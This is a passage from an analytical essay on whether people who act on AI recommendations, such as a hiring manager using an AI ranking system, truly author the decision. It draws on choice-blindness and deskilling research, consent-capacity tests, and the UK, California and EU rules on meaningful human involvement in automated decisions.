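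Weighing information is harder to observe, and assessors can disagree about whether the same patient has done it. Clinicians sometimes use a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and gives up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciating that the information applies to oneself, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice, according to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*. The reasoning score depends partly on whether the choice follows from the patient's own explanation. The interview has no total score or pass mark, so the clinician still has to make a judgment.

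According to *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease*, patients show understanding by paraphrasing what the clinician told them, and the interview's reasoning section covers whether they mention consequences that the clinician did not tell them about. Both details would be useful outside medicine. For example, a manager could try to name a consequence of appointing Hanna that appears nowhere in the AI system's text.

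However, capacity is an ability, and the hiring manager almost certainly has it. Authorship requires the manager to have used that ability on this decision. A capable manager can appoint the top-ranked candidate without considering the reasons, just as a capable patient can sign a consent form without reading it. The manager also learns about the candidates from the same system that ranked them, whereas a patient learns about an operation from a doctor who has a professional duty to mention the alternatives.

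### Defending choices one did not make

Psychologists have doubted people's accounts of their own reasons since at least 1977, so asking the manager for reasons may not show whether the manager weighed anything. That year, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment, which Wu summarises, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and participants instead described differences they thought they had noticed.

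Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied this in individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those they reported later, they noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

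Most participants gave reasons for choosing the swapped face, and raters found these as confident, detailed and emotionally engaged as the reasons people gave for their real choices. Some reasons referred to features that only the swapped face had, so they could not have explained the original choice. Others must have been about the original face, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

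Wu adapted the method to a task that companies use to train AI models. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of AI-written responses and picked the better one in each pair. For some pairs, they then saw a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and wrote why they had preferred it. Four times per participant, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

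Of the 200 written justifications, 42 (21%) drew on the swapped response, for example by praising a clear list of steps that the participant's original choice lacked. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the original choice, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either, so the 91% is not the rate at which people invented reasons. Wu used AI raters for most of this sorting, with some manual checks. The participants may not have had strong preferences to begin with, since their choices agreed with earlier raters' only 56% of the time, and chance would give about 50%.

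### People who notice but stay silent

Someone who notices a swap may not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this in two computer experiments with 64 people, swapping 8 of 30 choices. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, participants correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, a common sign of surprise, whether or not they had said anything.

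Many participants said they had kept quiet about a swap because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault. Most of those who never reported a swap assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report.

That estimate depends on people remembering afterwards what they had noticed, and some may have worked out the answer only after they learned of the trick. The estimate also varies a lot with the pictures. In the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, though this may be because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember.

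Other evidence is mixed. In a Singaporean replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 participants detected 17% of swaps during the task. Twelve participants mentioned at least one swap then, and another twelve did so when the researchers asked afterwards about any problems, for a total of 75%. However, Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up.

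The objection is a good defence of people's self-knowledge, but it doesn't make their stated reasons more trustworthy. Ten participants in the colour-photograph experiment never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew they had not chosen that picture, their fluent reasons for it are even weaker evidence of authorship than if the trick had fooled them.

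None of this shows that people usually invent their reasons. The participants had little at stake, and a manager who had spent a week on the applications would surely notice if the name on the contract changed from Hanna's to someone else's. But someone reading the manager's explanation can't tell from its confidence or detail whether the reasons in it produced the choice. (Shaw and Nave's chatbot users were similarly confident in answers that were often wrong.)

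### Making people write their reasons down

Asking for reasons may still be worthwhile if it changes how people decide. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in a university data science course (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026). Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short research proposal, and an AI model then suggested eight revisions to each proposal. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure.

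In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% | 16 |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% | 45 |

The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance, but the fall in acceptance of flawed ones is much clearer and occurred for all four kinds of flaw. Students who had to give reasons became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and did not just reject more of everything.

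Extra clicks alone don't seem to have the same effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Among those who had to write reasons, 16% did, although the difference between 31% and 16% was not quite statistically significant.

Why writing reasons helped is less clear. Writing takes longer than clicking, and being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would have made students reject sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of the extra time and effort. Half of the suggestions were also deliberately flawed, so the acceptance rates are a poor measure of how often students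 accept bad advice in ordinary use.

The students' reasons were often thin. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some repeated the benefits described in the AI model's output, such as better flow. Only 14 of the students who rejected the suggestion with the invented or misapplied theory said it was factually wrong. More said the theory didn't fit their argument. One wrote, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?"

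Writing a justification can improve judgment and still be poor evidence of authorship. A student who writes "it's reasonable" may have thought hard about the suggestion, or not at all. The correctness of a reason is also an unreliable guide. Ignoring a theory because it goes against one's argument is a bad habit in academic writing, but the reason was the student's own, which makes it better evidence of authorship than a more sensible phrase copied from the suggestion.

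Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who make students keep a log justifying each decision to use or reject AI output in 50 to 75 words, and who treat the log as a main piece of assessed work. The log may well make students think, but it is much less convincing as proof that they did, especially as a chatbot can write a 75-word justification in seconds. Similarly, a company that made its managers explain each appointment might get better appointments without learning who had authored them.

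### Tests that are harder to pass by copying

Teach-back is a standard way for doctors to check what a patient has understood. As *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes it, the clinician explains something, asks the patient to say what they understood, corrects any mistakes and checks again, as many times as necessary. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than other ways of informing patients before surgery. It also cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of hospital residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

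Checking is necessary because people misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found that how well people thought they understood consent information differed from how well they actually did. It reports that the consequences of refusing a procedure are one of the things people commonly misunderstand.

In hiring, an explain-back test would have the manager put the list away and explain why Hanna came out ahead. Passing mainly shows that the manager can repeat a reason in their own words. The manager also learns the answer from each correction, so one who passes on the third attempt may have understood very little when making the appointment.

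A more demanding test is to change a fact and ask the manager to predict the result. Someone at the company changes "managed twelve people" to "managed two" in a copy of Hanna's application and asks the manager whether the AI system would still rank her first. They then run the system on the altered copy to check the prediction. About half of the alterations should change the ranking, since otherwise the manager could do well by always predicting no change. Even then, a manager who guessed at random on ten alterations would get at least eight right about 5% of the time.

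An evaluator can ask the manager whether the system would still recommend a candidate if some fact about her were different. The answer shows how well the manager understands what drives the system. To examine the manager's own reasons, the evaluator has to ask whether the *manager* would still appoint her. If the manager's answers to the two questions never differ, either the manager and the system agree about everything or the manager has no view apart from the system's.

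A person who can predict a system's output may still judge the system poorly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better than people who couldn't, but were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

Another approach relies on the fact that a rationale is comparative. A manager who has one should be able to name Hanna's strongest rival and say why that person lost. The ranked list makes this too easy, because it names the runner-up and gives reasons. It would be harder to make the best case for the runner-up using something in the application that the AI system left out. (Coming up with rivals who are not on the list belongs to the test of unaided alternatives.)

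The best protection against echoing is to collect the manager's reasons before the manager sees the AI system's. The manager could receive the five applications in random order, without ranks or comments, and write down a preference and the reasons for it before seeing the system's ranks and comments. Those reasons can't have come from the system's comments. If the manager then switches to another candidate, comparing the notes with the final explanation shows which reasons are new. Tao and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures, including delaying the AI system's suggestions, made people more critical about which suggestions they adopted.

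This takes time managers may not have, and the AI system still chose the five applications. People may also stick to what they wrote out of pride. The reasons in the notes could also be invented, since Nisbett and Wilson's participants misidentified their reasons without an AI system involved.

### Decisions people cannot explain

One objection to testing whether the human understood the reasons is that it seems unfair to demand more of a person just because an AI system was involved. A recruiter with twenty years' experience may know within minutes that a candidate is right for the job and be unable to say why. When such a recruiter works alone, nobody concludes that someone else made the decision.

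Understanding doesn't have to be verbal. An experienced recruiter can look at altered applications and choose again without explaining anything, and that is enough to apply Fischer and Ravizza's test for guidance control. If the recruiter's choices don't respond to any relevant change, the recruiter lacks more than the ability to explain them.

Joint decisions also differ from solo ones because another party's judgment may explain the person's choice. The position of the stockings influenced people without their knowing it, but it did not reflect anyone's judgment about which pair was best. The order of an AI system's ranked list reflects the system's judgment, so a manager who is drawn to the first name because it comes first, and then thinks of reasons, is following that judgment without realising it. It is therefore fair to want more evidence from this manager than from someone who decided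 alone.

There is less reason to demand an explanation when the manager departs from the ranking. If the manager passes over the first three names, appoints the fourth and can only say that she seemed right, the ranking doesn't explain why she got the job. The manager probably made the choice, though perhaps on a whim.

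## Whether the human could have found alternatives unaided

A manager who passes over three names and appoints the fourth has still chosen from five people the AI system picked out of 200. The remaining test of authorship is whether the person could have produced options unaided. This test has three versions, which give different results if the manager in the hiring case appoints Hanna.

| Question | What it concerns | Answer for the hiring manager |
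|---|---|---|
| Could the manager have picked out Hanna? | The capacity to produce the chosen option | Uncertain |
| Could the manager have picked out anyone else worth appointing? | The capacity to produce some acceptable rival | Almost certainly yes |
| Did the manager name any candidates before seeing the list? | An act | No |

People can have a capacity, such as the capacity to consent to treatment, without using it. A manager who could have found four good candidates but never looked has the same capacity as one who spent a day looking.

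A test that requires the manager to have been able to pick out Hanna in particular is too strict. Anyone who read all 200 applications would have seen hers, but might not have shortlisted her. If she was one of twenty applicants who were about equally good, even an excellent manager shortlisting five would have had only a one in four chance of including her.

A test that requires only that the human could have found an acceptable alternative may be too lenient, since a manager who kept reading through a pile of applications would probably find a suitable person eventually. The test is harder to pass when the options don't exist yet, as when a manager who wants to stop staff leaving has to think up possible remedies.

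Naming candidates before the list arrives happens at a definite time and can leave a record. It is better evidence about a particular appointment than the manager's ability to name candidates, because the names can't have come from the list. But a manager who named nobody may still have been able to, and may not have bothered because the list was on its way.

### What a supplied list leaves out

Someone who can only pick from a supplied list cannot tell what is missing from it. Suppose the applicant the manager would rate highest of all 200 is not among the five. The manager can veto Hanna, and can explain in detail why she beats the other four, without suspecting that a better applicant exists. To suspect it, the manager needs some idea of who ought to be on the list, such as knowing that an advertisement like this one usually attracts people who have run a call centre.

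An incomplete list can also hide a conflict with a manager's own values. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a case, taken from work by Karlan, in which a hiring manager uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. The manager is committed to treating every applicant fairly, but such filters are prone to bias, and the manager can't tell from five good candidates whether the filter was fair. Users of older equipment often get a warning when something goes wrong. For example, a radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding their breath during a scan and pause it. AI systems usually give no comparable sign.

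However, a manager who could not draw up a shortlist alone might still discover what the list leaves out by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. The manager would need to be able to recognise a good candidate, but would not need the time or skill to search all the applications.

### The patient who could not devise a treatment

A patient with a damaged heart valve can decide to have one of two operations that a surgeon proposes, even if the patient had never heard of either and could not have devised any treatment. The rules on capacity to consent require patients to understand and weigh their options, but not to come up with them. If authorship required the ability to find alternatives unaided, hardly any patient could author a medical decision.

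A defender of the test can reply that the patient can think of some alternatives without medical training, such as refusing treatment, waiting a few months or asking another surgeon. The patient also knows things that the surgeon doesn't, such as how frightening the operation seems and how much it would matter to climb stairs again. These facts may settle which treatment is best for them. It seems that the patient authored the choice from a list of treatments that the surgeon authored.

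Some hiring managers are in a similar position. A manager who knows that the support team needs someone with patience, and uses that knowledge to choose among the five candidates, adds something the AI system didn't have. But judging candidates is normally part of a manager's job, whereas patients aren't expected to know about heart valves. A manager who adds nothing to the ranking, and couldn't have found anyone without it, therefore has a much weaker claim than the patient.

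The objection shows that a person can author a decision without passing the test. It does not refute the narrower claim that a person who could not have produced any of the options did not author the range of options, even if they authored the choice.

### What counts as unaided

People seldom make decisions unaided. Recruiters use spreadsheets, reference books and colleagues, so it isn't obvious why a test should take away an AI system and leave the other aids.

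Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that such tools can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

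Clark and Chalmers extended this to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, much as another person would recall it. They concluded that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They also considered the objection that real thinking consists of what a person can do anywhere, without equipment. They replied that what matters is whether the equipment is reliably there when the person needs it, since the brain also loses some abilities during sleep or drunkenness.

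If an AI system can be part of the manager's mind in this way, testing the manager without it is like testing someone with part of their brain switched off. The result might show very little about who decides when the manager uses the system.

In 2025 Clark argued, as *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises it, that generative AI can in principle become part of a person's thinking, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that ensure the outside process improves their own thinking rather than degrading it. *Doom Researching* itself separates uses that leave the judgment to the person, such as retrieving a reference, from uses in which the AI system determines what questions matter and what to conclude. Asking the system when Hanna started her last job is clearly the first kind of use, while asking it for the five best candidates is much closer to the second.

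Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that a language model used well does not meet the original conditions for an extended mind. One condition is that the person automatically accepts what the tool provides, as Otto accepts his notebook without checking it. People ought to check a language model's output, so the model is "consulted, not extended". This is a problem for a manager who wants to claim the AI system's list as a product of their own mind. The list is advice if the manager checks it, and if they accept it automatically, the system may count as part of their mind but they have rubber-stamped its output.

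Otto also wrote the notebook himself, whereas the manager did not put the five names on the list, and the same system could have supplied them to any other manager with the same requirements. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose an intermediate category for generative AI, between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend the mind into the world. This category may describe many joint decisions well, but it doesn't show how much of the result to credit to the person.

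A reasonable baseline for "unaided" is to remove the AI system's suggestions and leave the person everything else they would normally use, because the purpose is to separate the person's judgment from the system's. A calculator can stay because it doesn't suggest whom to appoint. If a colleague had supplied all five names, though, the same doubt about authorship would arise. Search tools are harder to classify. If the manager searches the 200 applications for the word "complaints", the manager has chosen what to look for, but if the tool also ranks the applications, it has started to supply the options.

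### Whether the ability survives

Using an AI system can change a person's ability to produce alternatives. Buijsman and colleagues treat competence as specific to a domain, so a manager could lose the ability to find candidates while remaining good at everything else. They cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were less able to perform audit tasks than other auditors with similar experience, and in which marketing managers became less creative when supported by machine learning. They also distinguish losing a skill from losing confidence in it. A manager who had lost only confidence could still find good candidates but might stop trying.

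Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, tested whether students learned from AI help or came to rely on it. In the experiment, 1,625 students in ten courses reviewed other students' study materials. For four weeks, software prompted them to improve comments that were too general or lacked detail. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the prompts, one lost them, one got a checklist instead, and one got both the prompts and the checklist.

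Students who lost the prompts wrote shorter and less relevant comments than those who kept them, and repeated their own earlier comments more often, according to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*. The checklist didn't fully make up for the loss. But all the students had prompts at the start, so the experiment can't show how well they would have written if they had never had any. They may have returned to their previous standard. Buijsman and colleagues accept that this may not be deskilling, but treat it as a sign that people can depend on AI help without acquiring the skill themselves.

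A study of experienced doctors comes closer to measuring a loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor who looks only at the marked areas will miss whatever the system misses, so finding adenomas without the system is a little like finding candidates who are not on the list.

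*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system, which was then on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the proportion in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

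The researchers did not randomise the periods before and after, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many of the examinations the study covered. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. Zhou also thinks the patients in the two periods probably still differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but this could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

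In the same study's later period, doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%. This difference could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. In that case, some of the fall in detection without AI had nothing to do with skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a looser measure than counting those with a confirmed adenoma.

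| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive when the system was off, and might have recovered if the centres had removed it. That would matter for the hiring manager, who uses the AI system for every post and so has no chance to recover.

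Earlier tools did not always weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They suggest that generative AI might be different because it also takes over composing thoughts, but they regard this as a hypothesis with limited support. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that deskilling currently has no established solution.

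How people get help may also matter. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes research comparing AI tutors that give tips at key moments with tutors that also help whenever the learner asks. Help on demand can erode practice and long-term skill, even when learners know it harms their learning.

### Options people think of after seeing the AI system's

Within minutes, a list might also narrow what people think of, long before they lose any skill. The studies described earlier, in which people's writing became more alike when they used AI, are consistent with this. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Candelon and colleagues (2023) in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft than when the consultants did the writing themselves. Once a draft exists, correcting it is the easiest task,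 and a consultant who is doing that may not look for another answer.

An AI system can influence people's later choices too. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people used a writing assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% did when it contradicted it. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with a biased AI system and continued to make more errors after the researchers took it away.

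The test of unaided alternatives can miss the influence of a system the human has used before. A manager who has used the same ranking system for three years may be able to produce five names without it, but only because they have learned its criteria. The names would be unaided in that the manager had not seen a list for this post, but the system would still have shaped the standard used to choose them.

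None of these experiments counted how many options people could think of before and after seeing a list. A direct test would give two groups the same 200 applications. One group would name everyone worth interviewing and then see the AI system's list of five applicants, while the other would see the list first. If those who saw the list first named fewer applicants outside it, the list would have narrowed their options.

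### Writing the options down first

The simplest practical test is to have the manager write down options before seeing the AI system's, and then compare the two lists with the final choice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recommends something similar for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI system and then check any disagreement. The paper presents this as a conceptual ideal and notes that nobody has shown it improves patients' outcomes.

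A related arrangement has worked in breast screening. Dembrower and colleagues (2023), whose study Buijsman and colleagues cite, replaced the usual two radiologists with one radiologist and one AI system working separately. A patient went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. Screening became more sensitive and took much less work. The radiologist also kept practising the whole task, which should help preserve the skill.

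Suppose that 40 people apply for another post. At three minutes each, the manager can read all the applications in two hours. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. The manager reads the applications and writes down Mei, Sofia, Ruth, Daniel and Karl, in that order. The company saves this list so that nobody can change it.
2. The manager sees the AI system's list: Priya, Sofia, Omar, Daniel and Lena.
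3. A second recruiter, who doesn't know which names came from which list, marks each of the eight people as suitable or unsuitable. All of them turn out to be suitable except Karl.
4. The manager appoints Priya.

The manager named four suitable people before seeing the AI system's list, and so passes two versions of the test. But the manager chose Priya, who was not among the four, so there is no evidence that the manager could have found that option unaided.

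The lists share two names, Sofia and Daniel. Whether this overlap suggests agreement depends on how many of the 40 applicants had a realistic chance. If all of them did, two random choices of five would share 0.6 names on average, so two shared names would suggest that the manager and the system agreed. If only ten did, random choices from those ten would share 2.5 names on average, and two shared names would be no evidence that the manager and the system had similar views about the serious candidates.

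Over many posts, the company could calculate the share of appointees who were already on the manager's own list. If this were true for 12 posts out of 20, the share would be 0.6. To interpret that figure, the company would also need to know how many of those 12 people were on the AI system's list, because when someone is on both lists, the figure doesn't show which list the manager followed.

The procedure is slow for posts with many applicants. Reading 200 applications at three minutes each takes ten hours, and the company probably bought the system to avoid that work. A quicker version is to read 30 applications chosen at random, which takes an hour and a half. There is about a 97% chance that those 30 will include at least one of the 20 best applicants, so a manager who can recognise good candidates should be able to name someone suitable. If one of the 30 is clearly better than all five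 people on the AI system's list, the manager has also learned that the list left out a strong candidate. But the sample usually won't include the person the manager finally appoints, so it can't show whether the manager would have picked that person out.

The score also falls when a person recognises a better option that they had not thought of. Suppose the manager at first passed over Priya because all her experience was in hotels. The AI system's comment mentions that she handled complaints on a night desk. The manager rereads her application, realises that the team needs this experience, and prefers her to Mei. This is a good use of the manager's own judgment, yet it lowers the score as much as appointing Priya because she came first. A manager who refused to consider anyone on the AI system's list would score 1, even if they turned down better candidates.

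Recognising a better option is a separate skill from having one available. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through difficult cases, either with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so good suggestions were available, but on average the doctors gained little from them.

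The manager's own list can help show whether the manager recognized Priya as the better choice or just copied the AI system. The company can ask the manager why Priya is better than Mei, whom the manager had put first. The AI system left Mei off its list and wrote nothing about her, so the manager has to make that comparison without its help.

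## How laws and courts decide whether a human made the decision

Data protection laws in the UK, California and the EU give people rights against decisions that no human really made. Regulators therefore need a way to tell whether the person who signed off on a decision actually made it. Courts faced a similar problem before AI, when judges copied one side's arguments into their judgments and when a tax office sent a computer-generated letter that no official had read.

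### The UK: meaningful human involvement

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) dates the current rule to 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced one article of the UK's data protection regulation with four. The rule covers only significant decisions, which change someone's legal rights or affect them to a similar degree, as refusing them a job can. An organisation may take such decisions without a human, but must then tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. According to Inside Privacy, the regulator describes this as a move from prohibiting such decisions, with exceptions, to giving people a right to challenge them.

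Parliament left "meaningful" undefined but required organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. It also let ministers declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

The regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On 31 March 2026 it published draft guidance with five criteria, which appear in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM is automated decision-making.) The human should:

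1. assess and review the decision at an appropriate point, so that there is an actual impact on the outcome
2. be able to influence the outcome
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
5. take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision rests.

The first criterion concerns what the person did, while the second and third concern what they could do. But "actual impact" can't require the reviewer to change the result. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager did just what the flag suggested. The variation test can explain why, since the manager would presumably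 have issued no warning if the records had shown that the clock was broken. However, the ICO doesn't state this, and its description would also fit a manager who had never declined to issue a warning.

The ICO expects the person to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the person can still change it. Having a manager hear complaints from rejected applicants a month later may be a good safeguard, but the original rejections remain solely automated.

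Designing or building the system doesn't count either. The ICO reasons that design happens long before any decision about a particular person, so it can't directly alter a specific outcome. A manager who writes a work test and a marking scheme, then has an AI system send the top scorer a final offer, has a good claim to have authored the standard for the appointment. But under the draft guidance, the appointment would probably be solely automated.

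Simple rules are an exception. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO says a human made the decision and the machine only applied it. But the ICO treats a system as making its own decision if it evaluates someone's letting history and behaviour to judge whether they are a risky tenant. Applying the marking scheme could fall into either category. A multiple-choice test with a pass mark of 70% is fairly close to the card rule. If the AI system judges how tactfully each applicant answered an angry customer, much of the judgment is its own, whoever wrote the scheme.

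The ICO's approach also changes the number of decisions in the original hiring case, because a decision affects each of the 200 applicants. The manager read about only five of them, so the other 195 rejections had no human involvement, however carefully the manager chose among those five. This seems common. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

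The criteria could still change. The ICO's consultation on them (2026) closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### California: a qualified reviewer

California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. Section 7001(e) of the regulations says that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, the human decision-maker must:

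- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three are necessary. The original hiring manager has the authority and may know how to read a ranked list, but probably fails the second requirement, because the applications are clearly relevant to the choice and nothing in the case suggests that the manager opened them. A manager who read the five applications and weighed them against the list could satisfy the whole definition even while appointing the first-ranked candidate every time.

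An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer mainly relied on. This was a test of how much the AI system influenced the person, and it would have covered the ranking system almost regardless of what the manager did. The final definition depends on what the person knows, does and is allowed to do, so a system can greatly influence a decision and still fall outside the rules.

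The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency proposed the regulations on 22 November 2024, published modifications on 9 May 2025 and adopted the final text on 24 July 2025. The modifications removed from the risk assessment rules a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement. California's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations on 23 September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions.

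In practice, both regimes leave it mostly to the organisation to show what the human did, and neither regulator presumes that a signature is enough. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. A Californian business that wants to stay outside the rules needs some way to show that its reviewer did the analysis.

### The EU: Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Rijo lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

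European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 that a decision remains "solely" automated under Article 22 if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. They required a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The power to veto a decision is therefore not enough if nobody is prepared to use it. Without these requirements, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve".

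The EU's Court of Justice addressed the same problem in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, when it considered whether a computed score could itself count as the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

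The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the company that knew how the score worked would owe the applicant no explanation under this rule.

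The bank had full authority to lend to people with low scores, so under a simple veto test the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice instead considered how banks behaved over many cases. This is close to the idea behind the human share, since an observer who knew that an applicant had a low score could predict the refusal almost perfectly. It also has the same weakness, because the refusals would match the scores even if the banks' staff had independently reached the same view. "Draws strongly" describes influence, and the rate of refusals is only indirect evidence of that.

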